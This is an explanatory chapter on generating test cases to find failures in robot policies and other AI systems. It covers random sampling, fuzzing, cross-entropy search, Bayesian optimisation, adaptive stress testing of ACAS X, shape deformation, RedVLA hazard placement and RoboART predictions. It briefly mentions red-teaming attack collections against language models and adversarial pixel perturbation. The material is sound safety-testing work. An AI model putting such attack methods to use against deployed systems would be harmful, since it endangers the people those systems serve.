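Covering arrays work well if most faults depend on only a few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises the institute's studies from 1999 to 2004, which found that one or two factors caused most software failures and that larger groups caused progressively fewer. NIST (2016) reported that neither its own researchers nor others had found a failure involving more than six factors.

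This pattern suggests that including every group of four to six factors would catch nearly all software faults. But an earlier summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive". The counts also include only failures that someone has found, and failures that need seven factors would be the hardest to find.

A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, suggests that conditional statements in the code may cause this pattern. In 7,685 conditional statements from aviation software, the number of conditions per statement followed a similar pattern to the number of factors per fault. A programmer who writes "if the altitude is zero and the volume is low" can introduce a fault that appears only when both conditions are true. A neural network that turns pictures into movements has no such statements, so this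 explanation gives little reason to expect the same pattern in its faults.

Arif and colleagues tested four image models and one text model with three kinds of change, each either absent or at one of five strengths. This gives 216 tests, of which one has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. If the changes act independently, their effects multiply. For example, a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under the three changes separately should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three.

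Because real changes may interact, they trained a second model on the tests with at most two changes and used it to predict the rest. The aggregate error across tests with three and four changes was below 7%, but the error reached 10.9 percentage points where all three changes were strong.

These results support testing pairs of changes to estimate how accuracy falls on average. They don't show that pairs will reveal a rare violation, because a model's average accuracy can stay high while one combination fails. The results also may not carry over to robots, because all five models were classifiers, which give one answer to one input, while small errors in a robot's movement can build up over a rollout. Arif and colleagues recommend running some tests with three changes when a tester suspects stronger interactions.

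### Random sampling and fuzzing

In *uniform random sampling*, a program draws each factor from its permitted range, with every value equally likely. The draws can fall between the levels of a grid, and the tester can stop at any time. This is a good first method when rollouts take little time and compute and nobody knows where the failures are.

Independent draws leave gaps. If a tester divides the range of cup positions into 25 equal slices and draws 25 positions, about nine slices are empty on average. *Space-filling sampling* spreads the draws more evenly. One version, *Latin hypercube sampling*, draws exactly one value from each slice of each factor and then combines the values of different factors at random. It fills the gaps in each factor but not in their combinations. Dividing each of six factors into a low and a high half gives 64 combinations, so 25 runs must miss at least 39 of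 them.

*Fuzzing* changes valid inputs at random while a program checks for crashes or violations. Some papers use the word more broadly. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, for instance, applies it to uniform random sampling. A fuzzer might drop the robot's camera frames or swap two of its sensor readings, or it might corrupt the tool calls the chatbot uses to look up the bank's records.

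Many software fuzzers keep a changed input if it makes the program run new code, and then change it further. Researchers have tested neural networks in a similar way, by looking for inputs that activate new groups of neurons. Arif and colleagues caution that activating more neurons does not necessarily reveal more errors and often makes the inputs less natural.

Fuzzing works well on software that reads a strict format, where one misplaced character can cause a crash. In ordinary messages, random character changes mostly produce spelling mistakes. Amazon instead had testers change the language, structure or medium of hand-written prompts and assess whether each change made a violation more likely.

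### The rule of three

Random sampling can also put an upper bound on a system's failure rate, even when the tester sees no failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the tester can give about 1% as a 95% upper bound. The *rule of three* approximates this bound as 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure.

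For the kitchen arm, 300 runs take ten hours, and a single failure among them raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To support the earlier standard of 999 successes in 1,000 rollouts, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, which take 100 hours.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. In the first section's kitchen example, the arm failed on 3% of days. If a tester drew the four combinations of cup and handle with equal probability, the arm would fail in half the runs. Drawing from the nominal distribution avoids this mismatch, but 300 draws still have a 22% chance of never including the wet cup by the knife, which occurs on 0.5% of days.

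The runs must also be independent, and draws in a Latin hypercube are not. Repeating one prompt 300 times gives a bound for that prompt only, and filling one template 300 times provides little evidence about what customers will write. An unsafe system can also get a clean result if the judge misses violations.

### Why these methods remain the baseline

A more complex generator is worth the extra effort only if it finds more failures, or different ones, than these methods do with the same number of rollouts. Simple methods can be hard to beat. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an analysis of 100 web pages that may have deliberately evaded a detector for fraudulent sites. The people who made the pages had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching logos. When a system fails that easily, an elaborate search mainly adds work. Random sampling also doesn't use a margin to guide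 it, so a poorly chosen margin can't steer it away from failures.

These methods are much worse at finding rare failures. Suppose the arm fails only when each of the six factors falls within one particular fifth of its range. Under uniform sampling, each run has a 1 in 15,625 chance of failing, so finding the first failure takes 521 hours on average, as long as running the full grid. People writing tests by hand are also unlikely to think of such a combination. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often and correcting the estimate afterwards, but the tester first needs some idea of which conditions are dangerous.

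Open-ended text, by contrast, has no short list of factors and levels. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁵⁷ possible 40-character messages, nearly all of them gibberish. The bank can apply the rule of three to real questions from its logs, but the logs won't include a fraud that nobody has tried.

Writing more prompts by hand doesn't guarantee coverage either. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks but found none that asked for harmful code, even though their models had been trained partly on computer code. Their informal tests also revealed a successful type of attack that was missing from the collection. Language models can write prompts far more cheaply than people can, but they may repeat the same few ideas.

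## Searching over numbers: positions, shapes and disturbances

A *guided search* uses the margins of earlier rollouts to choose the next test case, which random sampling doesn't do. The simplest version starts from one test case, makes a small change and keeps it if the margin gets smaller. It can get stuck at a *local minimum*, a case whose neighbours are all safer although a failure lies further away. Better methods use some of their rollouts to test cases far from the current one, so they are less likely to get stuck.

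### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method runs test cases in batches. The tester first describes where to look with a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector. A program then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of test cases from the distribution.
2. Run them and record their margins.
3. Keep the cases with the lowest margins, known as the *elites*.
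4. Replace the mean and standard deviation with those of the elites.

Suppose that only the cup's distance from its usual place varies, and that the first batch gives these results:

| Cup offset (cm) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (cm) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The six offsets have a mean of 9.5 cm and a standard deviation of 5.1 cm. If the program keeps the offsets of 11 and 14 cm, which have the lowest margins, the new mean is 12.5 cm. Both elites lie 1.5 cm from that mean, so the new standard deviation is 1.5 cm. About 95% of the next batch will fall between 9.5 and 15.5 cm. If a draw at 13 cm then has a margin of −0.5 cm, the tester has found a violation within a dozen rollouts.

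The name comes from the fourth step. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a distribution describes a set of data, and it is lowest for the bell curve with the elites' mean and standard deviation.

The method can get stuck if the distribution narrows too quickly. In this example, one step cut the standard deviation by more than two thirds. Another failure at 3 cm, in the gap between the first two cases, would now lie more than six standard deviations from the mean, so the program would almost never draw it. Keeping more elites slows the narrowing, as does moving only halfway to the new values, which here would give a mean of 11 cm and a standard deviation of 3.3 cm.

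A single bell curve is also a poor fit for two separate failures. If the elites lie at 3 and 15 cm, the new mean is 9 cm, where the arm may be safe. And if each number has its own independent bell curve, the curves can't represent an arm that fails when the cup is far away and slippery, or near and dry, but not in the other two cases. More flexible distributions can represent such patterns, but the tester needs more elites, and so more rollouts, to fit them.

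### Bayesian optimisation

A fast simulator can run large batches of tests. On a real robot arm, where each rollout takes two minutes, a tester may prefer to choose each test more carefully. *Bayesian optimisation* does this with a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the margins of cases nobody has run yet.

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. For each untested case, it gives a predicted margin and a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. It assumes that similar test cases have similar margins, so the uncertainty is small near earlier rollouts and grows with distance. The program fits the surrogate to a handful of rollouts, uses it to score thousands of untested cases, runs the case with the best score, and refits the surrogate with the new result.

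One common score is the predicted margin minus κ times the uncertainty, where the tester chooses κ and the lowest score wins. Suppose the surrogate has seen the six cup offsets above and the program is considering two more:

| Offset | Predicted margin | Uncertainty | Score with κ = 2 | Score with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cm | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 24 cm | 4.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.5 |

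With κ = 2, the program tries the offset of 24 cm, which is unexplored and could still produce a failure. Lowering κ to 0.5 keeps the search close to the best cases found so far.

Bayesian optimisation needs a graded margin and works best when searching over few numbers, about twenty at most by a common rule of thumb. With many more, almost every untested case is far from every earlier one, so the surrogate has little relevant data to predict from. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to ten times as many rollouts also takes roughly a thousand times as much computing, so the method makes little sense when the simulator can run thousands of cases a second.

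Sudden changes in the margin are also a problem, because a smooth surrogate blurs them. For example, the arm might hold the cup at a friction of 0.31 and drop it at 0.30. Corso and colleagues point out that even the standard margin from signal temporal logic can be non-smooth, and researchers have proposed smoother approximations for this reason. The worst case is a surrogate built for a margin that changes slowly over 10 cm when a failure is only 1 cm wide. Its uncertainty between two safe rollouts will then be too low, and the program won't test there.

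### Adaptive stress testing

In the examples so far, the tester fixes the whole test case before the rollout starts. But someone could bump the arm at any moment during the rollout. With 50 moments and three options at each (push left, push right or no push), there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) chooses the disturbances one time step at a time. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest total reward. It searches for the most likely failure because finding any failure at all is often too easy. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no self-driving car could avoid every such crash.

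The reward has three parts:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | The logarithm of the disturbance's probability |
| At the end, if the system failed | A fixed bonus |
| At the end, if it didn't | Minus the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from a failure |

The reward uses a logarithm because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probability of a sequence is a product. Adding logarithms ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying probabilities. Suppose the kitchen arm fails after either one hard push, which has probability 0.01, or three light pushes, which have probability 0.1 each. Ignoring the moments without a push, the total reward is −4.6 for the hard push and −6.9 for the three light ones. The hard push correctly scores higher, since 0.01 is more than 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

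The tester has to choose a bonus large enough that failures outscore misses, given the units of the miss distance and the length of the rollout. A rollout without pushes in which the arm misses the person by 0.06 metres scores about −0.06, so without a bonus it would outscore both failures. With a bonus of 100, the failures score 95.4 and 93.1 and rank above it.

### The aircraft collision study

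Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program whose internal memory they couldn't inspect, so they had the search choose *seeds*, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that using seeds avoids the complexity of directly controlling each of the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots.

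Seeds that are close in value can produce unrelated results. Seed 4,001 may produce a gentle turn and seed 4,002 a steep descent, so a search can't improve a seed by changing it slightly. Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of seed sequences. In each iteration, the program follows a branch of seeds it has already tried, adds a new one, completes the flight with random seeds, and uses the total reward to update its estimate for every seed along the branch.

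At each point in the flight, the program chooses among the seeds it has already tried there by calculating Q + c√(ln N / n) for each and taking the highest. Q is the average reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the program has tried the seed there, and c, which the study set to 100, controls how much the program explores. Suppose that after 100 visits, one seed has an average of −20 from 60 tries and another has −60 from 4 tries. Their scores are about 8 and 47, so the program picks the less-tried seed. A separate rule limits how fast the program adds new seeds to the tree. With the study's settings, it can choose among about 25 seeds after 100 visits to the same point.

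The main two-aircraft test covered 100 encounters, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations of up to 50 one-second steps. The sensors were perfect, and the pilots followed every instruction to climb or descend, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The search controlled the pilots' other choices, such as how sharply they turned. A failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft breached both the 500-foot and 100-foot limits from the earlier aviation example.

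The search found such a failure in 18 of the 100 encounters. For the other 82, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a failure was impossible or the search had missed one. The 18% is also a poor guide to how often aircraft would nearly collide. In almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for the system it replaced.

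The individual failures were more informative. In several encounters, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction. One aircraft was told to climb while it was above the other, but had dropped below it by the time the pilot responded. The climb then took it towards the other aircraft, and the instruction was reversed too late. In other failures, an aircraft turned unusually fast, or a pilot first flew against the instruction and then obeyed. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of ACAS X.

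They also gave likelihoods for some failures, with 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a crossing in altitude and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a fast turn combined with a steep descent. They called the second combination operationally very unlikely, although its likelihood is about twelve times higher. Both values are probability densities, which depend on the units and the number of steps. The flights lasted 36 and 48 seconds, so comparing the values is a poor way to decide which failure is more common.

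A variant of the method compares a new system with an old one. It runs both on the same seeds and rewards failures that occur only in the new system. A developer could use this after an update to look for faults the update introduced.

### What adaptive stress testing needs

The seed-based version needs a simulator it can reset and replay exactly, which rules out a real kitchen. It also needs a believable model of how likely each disturbance is. If that model underestimates how often people bump into the arm, the search may report the wrong failure as the most likely. A miss distance isn't essential, but without it the program can't distinguish a close call from a completely safe run.

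Once a search has found a failure, it uses all its remaining effort to make that failure more likely. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) object that this does not necessarily explore the range of possible failures. They instead work backwards from collisions to estimate the chance of failure from every state, then pick each disturbance in proportion to its own probability times the chance of failure in the state it leads to. For example, suppose a push has a probability of 0.1 and leads to a 20% chance of failure, while the absence of a push has a probability of 0.9 and leads to a 1% chance. The products are 0.02 and 0.009, so the program chooses the push 69% of the time. If the estimates are right, the rollouts follow the failure distribution.

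This method needs an estimate for every state, and the number of states grows quickly as cars are added. Each car in the driving simulator has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The five-car version therefore solves the problem for pairs of cars and uses a trained neural network to combine the answers. The method found more failures than random sampling or the cross-entropy method with both two and five cars. It would be hard to apply to the kitchen arm, whose joints, gripper and surroundings have far more combinations of states than two cars at a junction.

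### Bending objects until the robot fails

Goel and colleagues search over the shapes of objects. A computer stores a shape as a *mesh*, a surface made of small triangles with perhaps thousands of corners. The search moves only a few *handle points* and keeps other *anchor points* fixed, because moving every corner independently would involve far too many numbers and would mostly produce crumpled objects. With five handles, a test case is a vector of 15 numbers, three for each handle.

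To turn this vector into a complete object, their program gives every triangle a small matrix that describes how the triangle stretches and turns. A solver finds the corner positions that best fit all the matrices while holding the anchors still. The program then adjusts the matrices until the handles reach their targets. Generating one shape takes about 22 seconds.

Either a person or a vision-language model can choose the handles. Goel and colleagues showed ChatGPT-4o four views of each object, marked with up to 25 numbered points, and asked which groups of points would allow a meaningful change. For a bowl, it suggested a group on the rim that could widen or narrow the opening. A second prompt asked it to rank the groups, first by whether similar objects exist and then by how well they would test a robot's grasp. The model did badly on parts such as USB connectors, so people could choose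 those points by hand.

The search keeps 10 candidate shapes and runs for 10 rounds. In each round it makes small random changes to half of each candidate's handles, tests the new shapes, and refills the population with copies of those on which the robot performed worst. This resembles the cross-entropy method but doesn't fit a bell curve. Changing only half the handles helps preserve the parts of a shape that already cause trouble. In the grasping task, the search tests 100 shapes 64 times each, for a total of 6,400 simulated grasps per object. A search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

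Goel and colleagues tried the search on three tasks. One policy had to grasp 22 household objects and hold them while the arm lifted and shook. Another had to open a drawer. Two more had to insert a plug into a socket, one using position readings alone and the other also using 3D data from cameras. The table gives the largest relative drop in performance that the search found, so a fall from 80% to 20% success counts as a 75% drop.

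| Task | Handles chosen by the model | Handles chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76.3% | 63.4% |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% |
| Inserting a plug, position readings | 67.4% | 74.0% |
| Inserting a plug, 3D camera data | 77.7% | 71.7% |

Neither way of choosing handles was always better. People had a large advantage on the drawer, perhaps because the handle obviously matters.

These drops are probably somewhat too large, because each is the worst of many noisy results. If a robot's true success rate on a shape is 30%, chance alone typically moves the result of 64 attempts by about 6 percentage points. The shape with the lowest score tends to be one whose score was also lowered by chance. A tester can correct this by testing the robot on that shape again with new attempts.

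Goel and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using the 22 grasped objects:

| Handles | Random changes | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| Chosen by the model | 65.1% | 76.3% |
| All candidate points | – | 71.4% |

Random changes to randomly chosen handles produced a 63.3% drop. Using the model to choose the handles and guiding the search added another 13 points together. This combination also halved the success rate sooner, after 7.3 rounds on average, while the random versions needed all ten. Moving every candidate point did slightly worse than moving a chosen few, and it distorted the objects more. Random bending may be enough for a tester who needs only one bad shape per object.

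The failures also carried over to real robots. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two altered plugs and tried each 40 times. The robot inserted the original plug in 90% of attempts, one altered plug in 22.5% and the other in 55%. The simulator had predicted 25% and 45% for the altered plugs. With a different arm and 20 attempts per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. These drops are too large to be luck, but they cover only four printed shapes. Goel and colleagues caution that other tasks may transfer less well, and that their method finds failures but not their causes.

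### Moving a hazard into the robot's path

In RedVLA, Zhang and colleagues leave the task objects mostly as they are and search over the position of one risky object. With only two coordinates to vary, a poor starting point can still waste the whole search, because a robot usually ignores a knife in a far corner. They therefore first run the policy without a hazard and mark three kinds of region along the gripper's path:

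- *Transit regions*, where the gripper moves more than 5 cm within a second.
- *Grasping regions*, where it closes.
- *Vibration regions*, where it moves up and down repeatedly, with a range of more than 2 cm and at least three changes of direction within a second.

An annotator places the object in one of these regions and runs a stand-in policy. If the policy doesn't commit the intended violation, the annotator adjusts the object by hand until the policy does. A scene takes three to five minutes to build and check, and the final collection has 135 scenes.

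The automatic search then adapts each scene to the policy under test. After a rollout, it finds the point where the gripper came closest to the object or, for a grasping violation, the nearest point where the gripper closed. It moves the object 1 cm towards that point and tries again. For example, if a knife lies at (30, 10) on a grid in centimetres and the gripper passed at (30, 4), the search moves the knife to (30, 9). If that would make the knife overlap a bowl or the scene collapse, the search halves the step to 0.5 cm and keeps halving it until the scene is valid. It stops at the first violation or after ten rounds, so it can move the object by at most about 10 cm.

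This rule needs neither gradients nor a graded margin. It assumes that a hazard is more dangerous the closer it is to the gripper's path, which is reasonable for a knife or a glass. It would be less useful for a hazard such as glare from a lamp, which could matter most from a distance.

Zhang and colleagues tested their six policies on ten groups of scenes. OpenVLA had the lowest average violation rate (64.9%) and π0.5 the highest (95.5%). Averaged over their detailed results for all six policies, single-moment violations occurred in about 95% of trials, repeated ones in 94% and those that require two events in order in 77%. The text of their paper lists averages of 88.9% and 66.1% for the last two types, which do not match these results.

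The high rates reflect how often the search finds a violation more than how reliably any one scene reproduces it. When Zhang and colleagues reran the finished scenes on the policy for which they had optimised them, a single run produced the violation only 45.9% to 70.5% of the time. For π0.5, the rate was 59.3%, compared with 95.5% in the main results. The rates probably differ because the main figures count a violation at any point in up to ten rounds of search. A tester who wants to reuse a scene later should therefore report the rate from fresh runs.

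Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, show that the object's starting position mattered much more than its orientation. Steps larger than 0.5 cm gave violation rates above 90%, but steps above 5 cm produced many invalid scenes. Most of the improvement came in the first six rounds.

The scenes also worked on policies other than the one used in the search. Before the automatic search, the hand-built scenes produced a violation in 38.7% to 57.0% of single runs, depending on the policy. After a search on one policy, the rates on the policies tested rose by 10.3 percentage points on average. Scenes usually, but not always, worked best on the policy they were made for. Those made for OpenVLA caused violations in 65.4% of single runs on π0.5, more than π0.5's own scenes did. A tester could therefore start with scenes from an older policy and continue the search on the new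 one.

In the real-robot trials, Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on three tasks: putting a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl. Without hazards, both policies succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path, and the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. Each task had only ten trials, and nine violations in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The knife test is also easy to fail, since an arm that reaches for the target as usual will almost certainly touch a knife lying on it. The trials confirm that the policies don't avoid obvious hazards on real hardware, but they give less evidence about whether the fine positioning found in simulation carries over.

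### Are more capable policies less safe?

Zhang and colleagues report that stronger policies violated constraints more often, and suggest that better instruction-following may make unsafe behaviour more likely. In each of their three pairs of related policies, the one that completed more ordinary tasks also broke more constraints. The table orders all six policies by their success without hazards.

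| Policy | Tasks completed without hazards | Violations during the search | Violations when rerun once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 64.9% | 45.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 59.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 90.5% | 70.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.3% | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 98.5% | 91.6% | 69.5% |

During the search, only OpenVLA's violation rate differed clearly from the rest. Among the other five policies, the weakest had the second-highest violation rate. The two π0 policies differed by about two percentage points, as did the two VLA-Adapter policies, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap within each pair. The single reruns fit the claim better, because the three policies with the highest task success also had the highest violation rates. But each policy ran scenes made for it, so a difference between policies could come from the scenes.

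OpenVLA's low average comes mostly from a small part of the test. Zhang and colleagues give each of the ten groups equal weight, although they range from 3 to 35 scenes. Four groups, with just 14 of the 135 scenes between them, require two events in order. OpenVLA's violation rates in those groups were only 23% to 28%, compared with 70% to 98% for the others. If every scene counts equally, OpenVLA's average rises to about 87% and π0.5's to about 96%, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to 10.

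OpenVLA did so well on those 14 scenes because a policy that can't get through the first step of a task can't go on to commit the violation. To put a book on a lit stove, a robot first has to turn on the stove. Even without hazards, OpenVLA completed only 53.7% of the long tasks from which these scenes come.

Another test provides evidence against instruction-following as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues altered the inputs to a policy, apparently π0, but left the hazards in place. With an empty instruction, the policy completed only about half as many ordinary tasks but still broke the constraint in 81.9% of the hazard scenes. With a string of random characters, the rate was 84.7%. Covering parts of the camera picture reduced it further, to 63.7%. The policy seems to have made its usual movements whatever the instruction was, and the researchers had put the hazard in the path of those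 movements.

The hand-built scenes may also be easier for some policies than for others. Annotators adjusted each scene until the stand-in policy failed, so the scenes are tailored to make policies that move in a similar way fail. OpenVLA was the only one of the six policies that used a single camera view and planned one action at a time. If the stand-in behaved more like the other five, OpenVLA had an easier test.

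A fairer comparison would use the same scenes for every policy and count only the runs in which the robot reached the point where it could go wrong, for example after turning on the stove. A policy would then not look safer just because it was too clumsy to get that far.

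## Generating images and video

The searches over positions and shapes used a physics simulator to render what the robot's camera would see. A tester without a simulator of the real kitchen can instead alter photographs from the arm's camera or generate new images. The four main ways to do this each represent a different kind of problem.

| Method | Example in the kitchen | Condition it represents |
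|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | Shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, in the direction that most changes the policy's output | Someone tampers with the camera's digital signal |
| Standard corruption | Blur, darken or compress the whole picture | A dirty lens, a shaking camera, dusk or a weak connection |
| Semantic edit | Add a person near the table | The scene differs from those in the training data |
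| Generated rollout | Generate a video of the arm's next eight seconds beside that person | The robot's movements change the scene |

Pixel perturbation works because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a slight change to any one of the picture's 150,000 numbers shifts the policy's output by 0.0001. If a program uses gradients to choose the direction of every change, the shifts add up to 15. If a noisy camera sensor changes the same numbers in random directions, most of the shifts cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 0.04. A failure under pixel perturbation therefore shows what an attacker with access to the camera signal could do, but it is poor evidence of how the policy handles ordinary sensor noise.

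Standard corruptions leave every object where it was, which makes them useful for metamorphic tests, such as the ones Arif and colleagues ran on blurred traffic signs. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies controlled degradations to study whether models use the relevant evidence in a picture at all. If a chatbot gives the same confident answer after heavy blurring makes a photograph unreadable, the answer probably came from the wording of the question.

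A semantic edit can change the correct behaviour. For example, a robot arm that may sweep across an empty counter has to take another path once a person stands there. But testing the policy on a single edited photograph shows only how it would begin. The tester needs a rollout to find out whether the arm would hit the person.

### Predicting success from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton published in February 2025, tries to avoid the rollout. Its method, RoboART, estimates how often a robot would succeed in a changed scene without running the robot there. It needs photographs from ordinary runs, a list of changes to test, and access to the policy's internal calculations. It has five steps:

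1. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, alters photographs from the start of ordinary runs according to a written instruction, such as "add a person close to the table".
2. The editing model produces four versions of each photograph. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, picks the version that best matches the instruction. If none matches, the program discards the photograph.
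3. The program measures how far each edited photograph is from ordinary ones, as the policy represents them.
4. It sets a threshold for this distance, based on how often the robot succeeds in ordinary conditions.
5. It counts edited photographs beyond the threshold as anomalies. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies.

The distance in the third step comes from the policy's *embedding*, a list of numbers that its neural network computes from the picture when choosing a movement. In one of the two policies the researchers tested, this list has 512 numbers. RoboART compares the directions of two embeddings. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the results to get 24. It then divides by the product of the two lengths, 5 × 5 = 25, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a distance of 0.04. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are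 at right angles, the distance is 1. An edited photograph's score is its average distance from the five or ten most similar training photographs. Because each policy has its own embedding, the same red tablecloth can be an anomaly for one policy and not for another.

Both policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary runs, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary photographs. With 20 photographs held out from training, for example, the program would calculate 21 × 0.65 = 13.65, round up to 14 and use the 14th-smallest distance as the threshold. This rule comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, and limits the chance of flagging a new ordinary photograph to at most 35%. If 90 of 100 photographs edited to show a different table height lie beyond the threshold, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

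The researchers tested the predictions on a real robot arm that had to grasp objects under twelve conditions: red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue table background; an added black trash can, white trash can, laptop or candle; a person close to the table; and a different table height. For each condition, they edited 100 photographs and ran each policy at least 20 times, in more than 500 real trials overall.

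On average, the predicted success rate was off by 0.10 (ten percentage points) for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The researchers describe errors of this size as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. With 20 trials per condition, chance would make even perfect predictions miss by about 0.09 on average, so that description is reasonable for the first policy but generous for the second. The predicted ranking of the conditions, from most to least harmful, also matched the real ranking fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

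RoboART correctly predicted that a change in table height would affect the policy far more than a person close to the table. In the real trials, the new table height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. Such predictions are useful because people might expect the opposite, since the table height changed by only a few centimetres and the policy had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many positions.

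### Why an unfamiliar image need not mean failure

RoboART sets its threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs it flags matches the robot's failure rate in ordinary runs, about 35%. The calculation doesn't ensure that the flagged photographs come from the runs that fail. For example, the policy could fail with a familiar-looking cup because the gripper slips, or succeed with an odd-looking one.

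The embedding may also change in ways that have little effect on the robot's movements. A red tablecloth could put a photograph well beyond the threshold even though the arm still reaches for the right place. The conformal guarantee doesn't prevent such false alarms, because it limits only how often the program flags ordinary photographs. The link between unfamiliar pictures and failed tasks is a hypothesis, and each new policy needs some real trials to check it.

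The researchers tested this link separately by using real photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited ones. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with the edits. They had only about 20 real photographs per condition, versus 100 edited ones, so these predictions were noisier. Still, the result suggests that more realistic editing alone would not make the predictions accurate.

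The edits have their own faults. When the editing model changes the colour of the light, the shadows stay the same. It also edits each camera's picture separately, so a trash can may have one shape from above and another from the wrist camera. The vision-language model that rejects bad edits can make mistakes too. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tests such automatic evaluators by planting known errors, such as changing "dalmatian" to "labrador" in a description of a picture. A tester could do the same here by including an edit that removes the cup and checking that the model rejects it.

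RoboART also predicts only task success. The robot grasped objects about as often with a person nearby as without one, but that doesn't show that it kept a safe distance. A tester with the kitchen arm could use RoboART to choose which conditions to try first on the real robot, then measure the distances there.

### Rollouts in generated video

A *video world model* generates the camera images that would follow from a robot's actions, so it can show what happens after the first photograph. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) contrast these models with physics simulators, which need a carefully prepared digital copy of each object and struggle with soft materials such as cloth. A video model learns from recordings how things move, but it can get the physics wrong. Mei and colleagues warn that generated objects can appear, vanish or change shape in impossible ways.

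*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) tests robot policies in this kind of video. The team started with Veo 2, which generates videos from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. The resulting model uses *action conditioning*, which means it takes a picture of the scene and a sequence of robot poses and generates the pictures that would follow. The policy receives these pictures and chooses its next movements, and the model continues the video from there. Each rollout lasts eight seconds, and a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

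The robot has two arms and four cameras: one above, one at the side and one on each wrist. To keep the views consistent, the team tiled all four into one picture and trained Veo to generate them at once. To change a scene, the team first edits the view from above with an image-editing model. A second version of Veo, trained for this purpose, then generates the other three views to match. This addresses the mismatch between cameras in RoboART, although the generated views can still be wrong.

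The team compared the videos with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. For ordinary conditions, they used eight versions of a policy, five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in Spanish. For changed conditions, they used five versions of the policy and made four types of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
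- a small soft toy, 3 to 4 inches in size
- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches in size
- a new object that the robot had to handle

They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props as closely as they could.

To check whether the videos put the policies in the right order, the team used a measure called *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, the tester looks at every other policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, and records the largest difference in real success. The measure is the average of these differences. An invented example with three policies shows the calculation:

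| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Largest real difference in a wrongly ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 0 |

The simulator puts the first two policies in the wrong order, but their real success rates are only 10 points apart. The average ranking error is about 0.07, where 0 is a perfect ranking. This measure doesn't account for all three predictions being 15 to 30 points too low.

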